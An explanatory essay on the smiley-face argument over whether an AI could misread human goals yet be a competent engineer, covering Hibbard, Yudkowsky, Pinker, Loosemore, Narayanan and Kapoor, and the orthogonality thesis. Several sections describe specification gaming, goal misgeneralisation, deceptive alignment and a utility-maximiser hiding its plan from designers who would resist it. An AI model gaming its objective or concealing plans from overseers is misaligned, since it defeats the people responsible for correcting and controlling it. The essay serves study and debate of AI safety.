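# Could an AI that gets human goals wrong still be a competent engineer? The smiley-face argument

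## The smiley-face example and what the question asks

The smiley-face argument is a dispute about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could get human goals badly wrong and still be a capable engineer. In its central example, people build a machine to make humans happy, and it covers the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. To do that, the machine would need technology far beyond anything humans have. Critics find this absurd because a machine so wrong about happiness should also be bad at engineering. Defenders answer that the machine might know exactly what people meant and still pursue something else.

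The example began as a criticism of one goal specification. A goal specification is whatever designers use to tell a system what to achieve, such as a reward, a set of labelled examples, a test or an instruction.

### From happy faces to smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the specification in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He expected intelligent machines within about a century, and machines far more intelligent than people soon after. He distrusted rules like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, because rules are ambiguous and he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He proposed to give machines values instead, in two steps. First, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Then designers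 would hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and measures such as health and wealth, and would treat these predictions as values too.

A smile or a cheerful voice is a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Hibbard knew that proxies can go wrong, and he warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His column has no similar warning about the recogniser.

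Two years later the proposal came up in an argument about regulation. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence for neglecting politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked there on making AI safe, challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce. On 29 May 2003, Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed (he guessed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) be required to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the algorithm that recognised happiness.

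Yudkowsky replied the same day that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. He said the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard answered that this described a stimulus-response loop, not intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, in which happiness goes with family life, food and shelter, freedom, meaningful work and friends. Babies, he said, start from simple values such as warmth, milk and smiles, and develop a rich attachment to their mothers. He added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but has never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

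A year later, the example used smiley faces instead of mannequins. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned in a single sentence that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire the wrong utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A solar system tiled with tiny smiley faces might then score very well. The best-known version is in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, available as a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) and in print in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). That version refers to the galaxy instead of the solar system.

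The chapter compares Hibbard's plan to a story about a US Army neural network. Yudkowsky admits the story may be apocryphal, and he tells it again in a later essay, *Magical Categories*. In the story, researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of plain forest, and it then sorted 100 further photographs without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their tank photographs on cloudy days and all their forest photographs on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks. A recogniser trained on smiling and frowning people could have a similar hidden flaw and count a tiny drawn smiley as a smile. Nobody would notice during development, when the machine could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it had nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale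 of molecules), it could manufacture tiny smileys instead.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called these assumptions contradictory. He also thought the example was unfair, because in a 2004 paper he had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning and is corrected by the people it recognises. In June 2006 he explicitly repudiated the hard-wired version. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage, arguing that it was easier for outsiders to follow and that the newer design had the same problem. Hibbard has a point, since he had already given up the design in the famous example. But people still argue about the example because the worry applies to any goal that a machine learns from examples.

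### What misreading a goal can mean

Saying that the machine "misread" its goal conflates three faults. A perceptual error is a failure to tell two things apart, such as a drawn smiley face and a human face. An interpretive error is a failure to grasp what the person who set the goal meant. In a motivational mismatch, the system grasps what the person meant but pursues something else. How much the smiley case counts against a machine's competence as an engineer depends heavily on which fault occurred.

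| Fault | What it would look like in the smiley case | What it would imply about other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | The system takes the drawings for people | Probably poor at any work that relies on recognising objects, engineering included |
| Interpretive error | The system sees that they are drawings, but believes its designers would be content with them | A weak grasp of people; physics and chemistry might be unaffected |
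| Motivational mismatch | The system knows its designers wanted happy people, and makes drawings because its own goal ranks them higher | Nothing, taken alone |

Showing the system a photograph and a drawing would expose a perceptual error, and asking it what its designers wanted would expose an interpretive one. A system with a motivational mismatch would pass both tests, so only its later actions would reveal the fault.

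Yudkowsky's versions of the example do not all describe the same fault. In the 2003 version, the machine waits to replace people with mannequins until it can win the fight, so it must know that people would object, which makes the fault a motivational mismatch. The 2006 version sounds more like a perceptual error because it depends on how a network would classify a picture, although Yudkowsky insists that classifying two things alike is different from being unable to tell them apart.

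Hibbard's two-step design makes it harder to say whether the machine's error is one of perception or motivation. Designers would first train the recogniser, then freeze it inside a larger machine with its own world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen if it acts. The frozen recogniser could confuse drawings with people while the world model kept them distinct. The confusion would then be a perceptual error in the recogniser and a motivational mismatch in the whole machine. So a critic who says that no intelligent machine could make such a mistake has to specify which part of the machine they mean, and a defender has to explain why anyone would build a machine whose goals stay frozen while the rest of it learns.

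### Two routes to the same outcome

Researchers who study learning systems distinguish two ways a system can do the wrong thing well. The first is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in their 2020 article of the same name as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their cases, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue block. Recent papers often call this reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses both terms for language models taking undesired actions that score highly.

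Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when designers reward the right thing, which they failed to do in the Lego case. The system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two learned functions, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, can both do well on the training data and still differ on later data. Which one the system learns then depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance. In the smiley case, *f*<sub>1</sub> might respond to happy people and *f*<sub>2</sub> to anything with two eyes and an upturned mouth. The two are indistinguishable in training as long as every upturned mouth there belongs to a happy person.

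Most failures of this kind are plain breakdowns, and Shah and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. In the new situation, the system must still be capable of the intended task, by which they mean that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the system to have an inner representation of a goal, let alone a desire.

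One of their experiments shows both sorts of failure. An agent in a simulated landscape earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully round every obstacle while its score fell further below zero, leaving it worse off than if it had done nothing.

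Another of their experiments comes closer to Yudkowsky's story. An agent collected apples for reward and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always about, and tested it over 200. In the longer runs it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on gathering shields it had no use for, at the expense of apples. The agent's own success had produced the situation in which the two goals came apart. Nanotechnology does the same job in the smiley story. (The remedy was undramatic. Agents trained for 100 steps had met monster-free stretches, and behaved properly.)

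Either label fits the smiley faces, depending on what we assume the designers asked for. If they asked for smiles, they specified a proxy and the machine gamed it. *Magical Categories* has a grisly version of this, in which the machine has a flawless concept of a human smile and wires people's faces into permanent ones. If the designers labelled only truly happy people as happy, and the machine learned "smile-shaped" from those correct labels, the fault is misgeneralisation. The 2004 sentence about a machine that "may acquire" the wrong utility function most naturally describes this second case.

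Hibbard's original design could fail in both ways at once. The recogniser would misgeneralise, and the larger machine would then game the recogniser that rewards it. Krakovna and colleagues allow for this, noting that a reward learned from human feedback can be faulty because it generalises poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also describes the two faults as compatible in one system.

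### Possible, and likely

Nanotechnology entered the discussion before the smiley faces did. Hibbard's column reports the technologist Bill Joy's call to ban intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, all of which could copy themselves and so escape human control. Biological weapons raise a similar fear, since something that spreads by itself can do great harm from a small start. Yudkowsky's chapter gives another reason to consider nanotechnology, which is that a mind much faster than ours would find human hands unbearably slow and would look for the quickest way to get faster tools. Nanotechnology and biological weapons have since become standard measures of dangerous competence, because a design that merely looks convincing won't work.

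Whether a machine with a foolish goal could reach that level is two questions. The first is whether it is possible for a single system to combine a wrong goal with engineering skill. One clear case would show that it is. The sphere-following agent is already a simple case of this kind, though steering round obstacles is a long way from engineering, and the agent needed very little understanding of people or of anything else.

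The other question is whether wrong goals and engineering skill tend to occur together in the systems people build, given how they train those systems and test them before release. Someone can answer yes to the first question and no to this one. A single example won't settle it either way, and cases are hard to count. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in real settings a wrong goal often comes with a failure of ability, which makes it hard to tell which came first. All the examples of goal misgeneralisation that the review found came from demonstrations rather than systems in use.

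Reliability matters to both halves of the combination. It means how often a system's work succeeds in real use, as opposed to its best result or its test score. A project of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success and no way to fix mistakes, succeeds only about 37% of the time. A machine could therefore occasionally produce a brilliant design and still be unlikely to finish a large project.

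Some wrong goals make a system's engineering less reliable. A system that games the tests of its own designs will produce designs that pass the tests but fail in use, and to that extent the critics are right that bad goals and bad engineering go together. But the smiley-face machine needs working nanotechnology to achieve its foolish goal of filling a galaxy with smiley faces, so it has good reason to get the engineering right.

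## The case that such an AI would be too incompetent to be dangerous

The critics who find the smiley-face story absurd don't claim that foolish machines are harmless. The AI researcher Alan Bundy argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016) that the threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these machines endanger individual people but not humanity.

At its strongest, the critics' argument goes like this:

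1. To take control of a planet or a galaxy, an AI would have to perceive things accurately, understand people, weigh many requirements at once, and find and correct its own mistakes.
2. An AI that makes smiley faces when people wanted happiness has made an elementary mistake, and has stuck to it against all the evidence.
3. The abilities that would have prevented this mistake are the same abilities that a huge engineering project needs.
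4. So an AI that makes the mistake would fail at the engineering too.
5. Its failures would show while it was still weak. Either it would never become powerful, or people would notice and refuse to give it power.

It follows that no AI will be both that wrong about its goal and that powerful.

Bill Hibbard, Steven Pinker and Richard Loosemore each give a different reason to think that understanding human goals and doing engineering require the same abilities. Loosemore also argues that a confused machine would never become powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people would never give such a machine power, which could be true even if the other three are wrong.

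Premise 2 is easy to accept too quickly because it describes the smiley faces as a mistake. They are a mistake if the machine misperceived a face or misunderstood a request. But a machine with a motivational mismatch is getting what its goal ranks highest, so there may be no mistake for better abilities to prevent.

### Telling a face from a drawing

Hibbard made the shortest of these arguments in 2006. He said that Yudkowsky's story requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He added that even a feed-forward network, a simple neural network in which signals travel only from input to output, can learn to tell the two apart. He also pointed out that face-recognition systems were already good at picking out particular people in surveillance video.

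This is a good argument that the AI would not make a perceptual error. It is hard to see how a machine could make the very fine distinctions needed to build things at the scale of molecules and still mistake a microscopic drawing for a person.

The argument is weaker against a faulty goal. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, found Hibbard's reaction quite reasonable but also quoted Yudkowsky's 2011 reply. Yudkowsky pointed out that designers could train a network on a million pictures and still not know how it would classify a molecular smiley, if none of them showed one. So even if a network can learn the difference, this one may not have. Yudkowsky also thought a better recogniser wouldn't help much, because even if the designers somehow excluded every drawing and tiny doll, the machine would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available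 matter allowed.

Part of Hibbard's own reply also helps his opponents. He complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, with one particular algorithm. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If so, an AI with excellent perception could still have a bad motive. In his own two-step design, the two assumptions he calls contradictory could both be true, one of the world model and the other of the frozen recogniser.

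### Understanding people as part of intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), recounts stories about machines that take their goals too literally. One is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. Another is told to make paper clips and turns the reachable universe into them. A third is told to make people happy and either puts everyone on a dopamine drip or covers the galaxy with smiley faces.

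Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting". They require humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He thinks no AI could fit that description, because intelligence consists of choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means from context. He does not see these abilities as extras that engineers might forget to install.

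Ordinary engineering supports this argument. A bridge has to be strong, light, cheap and quick to build, and a designer who considered only one of these would produce a useless bridge. Clients also give vague instructions, and an engineer who took them all literally would keep building the wrong thing. An AI that could neither balance competing goals nor interpret vague instructions would probably never develop nanotechnology.

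Pinker makes a strong case that a competent machine would not misinterpret its instructions, at least if it takes them in words. His argument about conflicting goals is weaker, because a machine can weigh only the goals it has. If the machine at the dam has no goal that drowning people would violate, then flooding the town involves no conflict, however good the machine is at weighing goals.

Another passage in the same essay makes Pinker's position harder to defend. Before he turns to literal-minded machines, he argues that the fear of a superintelligent AI wanting to enslave us confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, he says, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goals themselves are "extraneous to the intelligence". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a clever machine must crave power, but it also implies that being clever wouldn't make a machine want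 what people want.

He also calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a collection of modules with knowledge about different jobs. A computer might recognise faces or simulate the climate but be unable to charm a mate. He describes the AI systems of 2019 as idiot savants, each with little ability outside the problem its makers set it. If intelligence works that way, a machine could have an excellent module for chemistry and a poor one for human intentions, which looks very much like the combination he says is absurd.

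Pinker's position can be made consistent. He says that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat", since it would need people to give it control of the things that build its processors, supply its power and move objects about. A machine that conquered the galaxy would therefore need nearly all the gadgets, including the one for dealing with people. On this view, a really dangerous AI would still understand us, but whether it did what we want would depend on how engineers had built and tested it, not on its intelligence.

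### A machine that cannot admit mistakes

Loosemore, then at Wells College, gave the most detailed version of the incompetence argument. The "maverick nanny" in his paper's title is an AI whose job is to maximise human pleasure, and which puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thinks people believe stories like this because they picture only one kind of AI, which he calls "canonical logical AI".

Such a machine is built around a set of symbols, each of which stands for something identifiable in the world. It uses rules of logic to combine the symbols into statements, give each statement a degree of truth, and derive new statements from old ones. The machine's goals are also such statements. A planner breaks each goal into smaller goals, and a utility function scores possible states of the world so that the machine can choose the actions with the best expected score.

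According to Loosemore, people who write about AI risk assume that this machine also follows a "doctrine of logical infallibility". Under this doctrine, once the machine reaches a conclusion, it never considers that its own reasoning may have led to an absurd one, whatever evidence turns up. The name is slightly misleading, because the machine can still have uncertain beliefs, such as that a plan has an 80% chance of working.

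He argues that no superintelligent machine could work like this:

1. A superintelligent machine would know its own limits. It would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that new information can overturn what it believes, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that it has to cut its searches short, and that the stopping point can change the answer.
2. Its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan comes from a design error, and the evidence is on their side.
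3. It carries on as if it couldn't be wrong.
4. So it knows that it is fallible and behaves as if it were infallible. A system with that contradiction at its core could not be superintelligent.

A longer web version of the paper, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds an argument from development. Loosemore asks why anyone would expect the machine to ignore an inconvenient truth only once. He says it more likely did so throughout its "childhood", and asks how it could then have become superintelligent.

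The argument from development is a serious problem for any story in which the machine reasons badly. A machine that dismissed every failed experiment would never learn chemistry, and one that never accepted correction about what people meant would remain hopeless at dealing with them. The argument therefore counts against stories that rely on perceptual or interpretive errors, especially errors that survive repeated correction. It also explains why a fault in one area should spread to others, which the charge of contradiction does not.

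But the smiley-face machine could reason well. It could accept that its programmers meant something else, are horrified, and made a mistake when they wrote its goal. It could revise all its beliefs in line with the evidence and still carry on, because nothing in its goal refers to what the programmers meant. (Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, gave Loosemore roughly this answer.) Step 3 would then be wrong about the machine, which could act on a goal its programmers regret without any false belief about its own reliability.

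Loosemore has a fair complaint about how his opponents describe their machines. He quotes a Q&A from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation, that describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" which might nevertheless rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. If the machine were benevolent in the ordinary sense, forcing people into jars would be a gross blunder about its own goal, and Loosemore would be right to doubt its intelligence. The story makes sense only if the machine had a different goal all along, such as a measure of happiness that people in jars would satisfy.

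Designers could perhaps make the machine ask before it acts. Yudkowsky had suggested extra code to compare the machine's goal with what its programmers say they intended, but he worried that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore replied that a machine that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anybody. He argued that it would skip the question only if it ranked efficiency above everything else, and that designers could easily rank efficiency lower.

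He is right that a rule about asking first is different from a quantity to maximise, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't show that such a rule would fail. But somebody still has to write the rule so that it covers the right actions and stops the machine from misleading or pressuring people into agreeing. The rule is therefore another goal specification, and designers can get it wrong in the same ways as the first.

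Loosemore's remedy is a different sort of mind, which he calls "swarm relaxation". It consists of many small elements, many of which don't represent anything in particular. Weak constraints connect the elements, so that each one's state slightly influences others, and they keep changing until the system settles into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Motivation works the same way. In a decision about dopamine drips, the idea that pleasure is good would be one weak constraint among thousands. Others would come from people's protests, the programmers' objections, and whatever the machine had learned about forcing treatment on people, so one badly worded goal could not decide the matter alone.

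Loosemore counts human minds as swarm relaxation intelligences. He says that about seven billion of these already exist, whereas nobody has built a canonical logical AI that works at anything like the human level. In the longer version, he concedes that nobody has built a complete artificial swarm relaxation system either, only parts of one, such as neural networks. He also predicts that a canonical logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system, with its checking code in the most secure place possible.

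The seven billion humans are awkward evidence for Loosemore, because some people do terrible things on purpose even though they balance countless considerations and understand each other fairly well. Neural networks don't clearly support his case either, since the language models that game their tests are neural networks. He could reply that developers train those models to earn a reward, which brings back the single score he wanted to avoid.

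His prediction about self-redesign is also too strong. A machine has a reason to repair its reasoning, because bad reasoning gets in the way of almost any goal, but that doesn't give it a reason to let its programmers veto the goal itself.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Loosemore objects to technical definitions that would let a relentless optimiser count as superintelligent, and he wants the word to mean what humans have. He may be right about the word, but a machine that can design working nanotechnology is dangerous whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.

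### Failing the early tests

Hibbard, Pinker and Loosemore all have reasons to doubt that a machine could be a superb chemist and also take every instruction literally. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that such a machine might exist, because their argument is about what people would do with it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the fear of an AI catastrophically misinterpreting a command relies on dubious assumptions about how people put technology to use. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that organisations will adopt it slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. On this view, a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gave it access to important decisions. A system that took commands too literally, or lacked common sense,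 would fail these earlier tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system therefore has to behave appropriately in increasingly consequential situations before people adopt it more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

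Pinker had made a similar point, that engineers develop technology in small steps, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century.

Testing should catch errors of perception and interpretation that show up in ordinary use. It would soon expose a household robot that mistook drawings for people, for example. Testing is much less likely to catch a fault that appears only when the machine has powers it lacked during the tests. Short episodes similarly hid the fault in Shah and colleagues' apple-gathering agent. Testing may also miss a fault in a machine that knows what the testers want to see.

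Narayanan and Kapoor call this last possibility "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation but does harm once it has enough power. They acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception. But they regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the system. They may be right, but their argument here is that developers would catch a competent machine, which does not support the claim that the machine would be incompetent.

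Narayanan and Kapoor return to the argument about incompetence when they discuss agents that learn by maximising a single objective over a long period. Such agents are notorious for gaming their objectives. One of them, in a boat-racing game, kept circling the same area to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents of this design to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. The boat example fits that expectation, since the circling was harmless.

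Examples elsewhere in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give some reason to doubt their confidence in testing. The developers of an early Bing chatbot apparently didn't expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved erratically in longer ones. Google's Gemini image generator seems to have been released without any tests on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor say that, fortunately, neither application was very consequential. But they also describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had information that it would lack when doctors needed a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why careful organisations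 are slow to adopt complex AI, but it also shows that a faulty system can pass early tests and reach patients.

The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* opens with the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After the company released an untested update, Grok declared itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It adds that individuals can bypass cautious institutions, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal process at their hospitals. The group accepts that monitoring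 and similar controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that AI will stay at that level.

The Grok episode partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The failure was obvious and the company did switch the chatbot off, but the shutdown was short, and nobody had required the new version to be shown to be reliable first. Thorough testing is evidently a habit of careful organisations that a company in a hurry can skip. A chatbot that breaks down so publicly is still a poor candidate for a long engineering project, so the reply weakens the claim about testing more than the claim that confused machines are incompetent. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) that they have changed some of their views on AI safety after this year's loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. They remain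 cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment and the right policies, methods of control can keep pace with AI's abilities.

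## The case that understanding a goal and pursuing it are separate

Yudkowsky agrees with Hibbard that a superintelligent machine could tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He thinks this is beside the point, because telling two things apart is much easier than deciding how to classify them. A simple program can check whether two photographs differ by comparing their pixels, without representing what they show. But to decide whether a new photograph shows a smile, the program must first acquire a concept of a smile.

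### Where a machine gets its idea of a smile

Suppose designers train a recogniser on a few pictures, labelling three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. Much later, the recogniser comes across another smile, another frown, a galaxy and a molecular smiley face. It could classify the molecular smiley face as positive or negative, and either choice would fit every label the designers gave it.

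Yudkowsky calculates how many concepts a learner can choose from. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. A concept sorts each image into positive or negative, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of that number. A learner with no preference among concepts would need a label for every possible image to narrow the possibilities to one. Real learners need far fewer labels because they have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some concepts over others. The machine's bias therefore determines whether it classifies the molecular smiley as positive or negative, and that may not match what the designers had in mind.

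The huge number proves less than it seems to. Children also learn what a smile is from a limited number of examples, and they grow up to agree about most cases. To show that a machine would probably draw the line in the wrong place, Yudkowsky would need an argument about that machine's particular bias, which the calculation doesn't provide.

Yudkowsky also explains why the right answer seems so obvious to us. Hibbard refuses to count a molecular smiley as a smile because he knows he doesn't want a machine to make them. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. We rarely notice that where we draw the line depends on what we want the category for. New technology also creates cases that nobody had to think about before. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life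 support of someone with severe brain damage. Yudkowsky uses the term "fallacy of magical categories" for the assumption that a machine will learn all these judgements from a simple word such as "smile" or "good" and some examples.

A model trained on human labels can also learn judgements that nobody meant to teach it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which GPT-2, an early language model, was trained to write summaries that human labellers would prefer. The researchers told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the model learned to copy. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The labellers strongly preferred the copied summaries, although the researchers did not. The researchers suspected that the labellers, who wanted to work quickly,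 had adopted a rule of thumb that copied summaries were good, and that the model had learned this shortcut along with the labellers' standards.

Yudkowsky's argument is about the concept inside the machine's goal, which might stay wrong even if the machine knew all about Hibbard's concept.

### The genie who doesn't care

Rob Bensinger took up this point in 2013, in reply to Loosemore. He imagines someone who asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil their values. The result is disastrous, but the person argues that it was impossible, because a superintelligent genie would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody made this one hate them. Bensinger answers that the genie knows what they meant but doesn't care.

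Bensinger argues that designers can't simply tell the machine to do what they mean, because they have to write its goal at the start, when neither they nor the machine understand human values very well. He expects this first version, which he calls the seed, to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. A later version may understand human values perfectly, but it will already have a goal, and that understanding won't by itself change the goal. The programmers also can't consult the later version when they write the seed's code, because it doesn't exist yet.

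Programmers might instruct the seed to replace its goal with a better one once it is clever enough to know what would be better. Bensinger thinks this only moves the problem, because someone still has to turn "better" into a test the seed can apply. If the test is slightly wrong, the machine will rewrite itself to pass that test. He accepts that code that made a machine truly care about its programmers' intentions would be enough, but he thinks writing such code is the problem people hoped to avoid.

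He also expects designers to work out how to build intelligence first. More people are working on it, and intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, while kindness to humans is useful for hardly any. A machine with a slightly faulty goal would therefore have good reason to become more intelligent, but not to become kinder. (He adds that reality corrects a machine's reasoning more readily than its ethics.)

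Bensinger's argument about timing depends on his scenario in which a seed AI soon outgrows its makers. If a machine came to understand people well while it was still weak, its designers could use that understanding to write or repair its goal. They would still have to connect the understanding to the goal, because knowing what people want doesn't by itself make a machine pursue it.

### Forecasts and preferences

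Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to write this distinction down. In the standard picture, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ *P*(outcome | action) × *U*(outcome)

The agent's world model supplies *P*(outcome | action), which is how likely the agent thinks an outcome is if it takes the action. Its goal supplies the utility function, *U*. The agent multiplies *P* by *U* for each possible outcome and adds up the results.

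Suppose a machine has two plans. Plan A has a 0.95 probability of producing 10<sup>9</sup> real smiles on the faces of happy people. Plan B has a 0.9 probability of producing 10<sup>15</sup> tiny pictures of smiles. Each plan produces nothing if it fails. The machine knows exactly what each plan would produce, and it never confuses a picture with a person.

| What *U* counts | Expected utility of plan A | Expected utility of plan B | Choice |
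|---|---|---|---|
| Happy people | 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 0 | A |
| Anything that a classifier calls a smile | 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | B |

The forecasts are the same in both rows. A machine that counts happy people chooses plan A, but one with a faulty classifier in its goal chooses plan B, which it scores almost a million times higher than plan A.

Suppose the second machine learns that its designers did not want plan B. This changes what it believes about the designers, but not how many pictures the plan would produce or how many points each picture is worth, so plan B still scores 9 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

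The belief can matter indirectly, because designers who dislike a plan may try to stop it. If they were likely to succeed, the machine would have to lower its estimate of plan B's chance of success from 0.9. But plan B would remain the better choice as long as that chance stayed above about one in a million. A machine that expected resistance would also have a reason to hide the plan, so understanding its designers better might make the machine harder to stop.

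A mistake in *P* can make the machine choose badly even by its own standards. If the picture factory really has only one chance in ten million of working, plan B is worth 10<sup>8</sup>, which is less than plan A. Mistakes in *P* can also undermine other goals. A machine that overestimated the strength of a material would build smiley factories that collapsed, and if it had a kinder goal, its hospitals would collapse too. A mistake in *U* does not make the machine's forecasts less accurate.

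Loosemore's charge of contradiction applies to a machine that ignores evidence about *P*. But the second machine can accept every correction to its beliefs and still act on *U* without contradicting itself, because *U* is a rule for scoring outcomes, not a belief that could be true or false.

Designers could make their own wishes count by writing a third *U* that gives no points to outcomes they reject. The machine's belief that they did not want plan B would then reduce that plan's score to zero. The formula therefore allows for machines that care what people meant, but somebody has to write that concern into *U*.

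### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general version of this idea the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end.

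The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception has much bearing on the smiley-face case, because making smiley faces is a simple goal that doesn't require a system to be stupid.

The thesis resembles the philosopher David Hume's idea that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about what its designers meant and have no desire to do it. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's idea. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires that override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs.

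Bostrom also doesn't claim that every goal is reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could be a superb planner either way. Someone who thinks it irrational to want a galaxy of smiley faces can accept the orthogonality thesis for the same reason.

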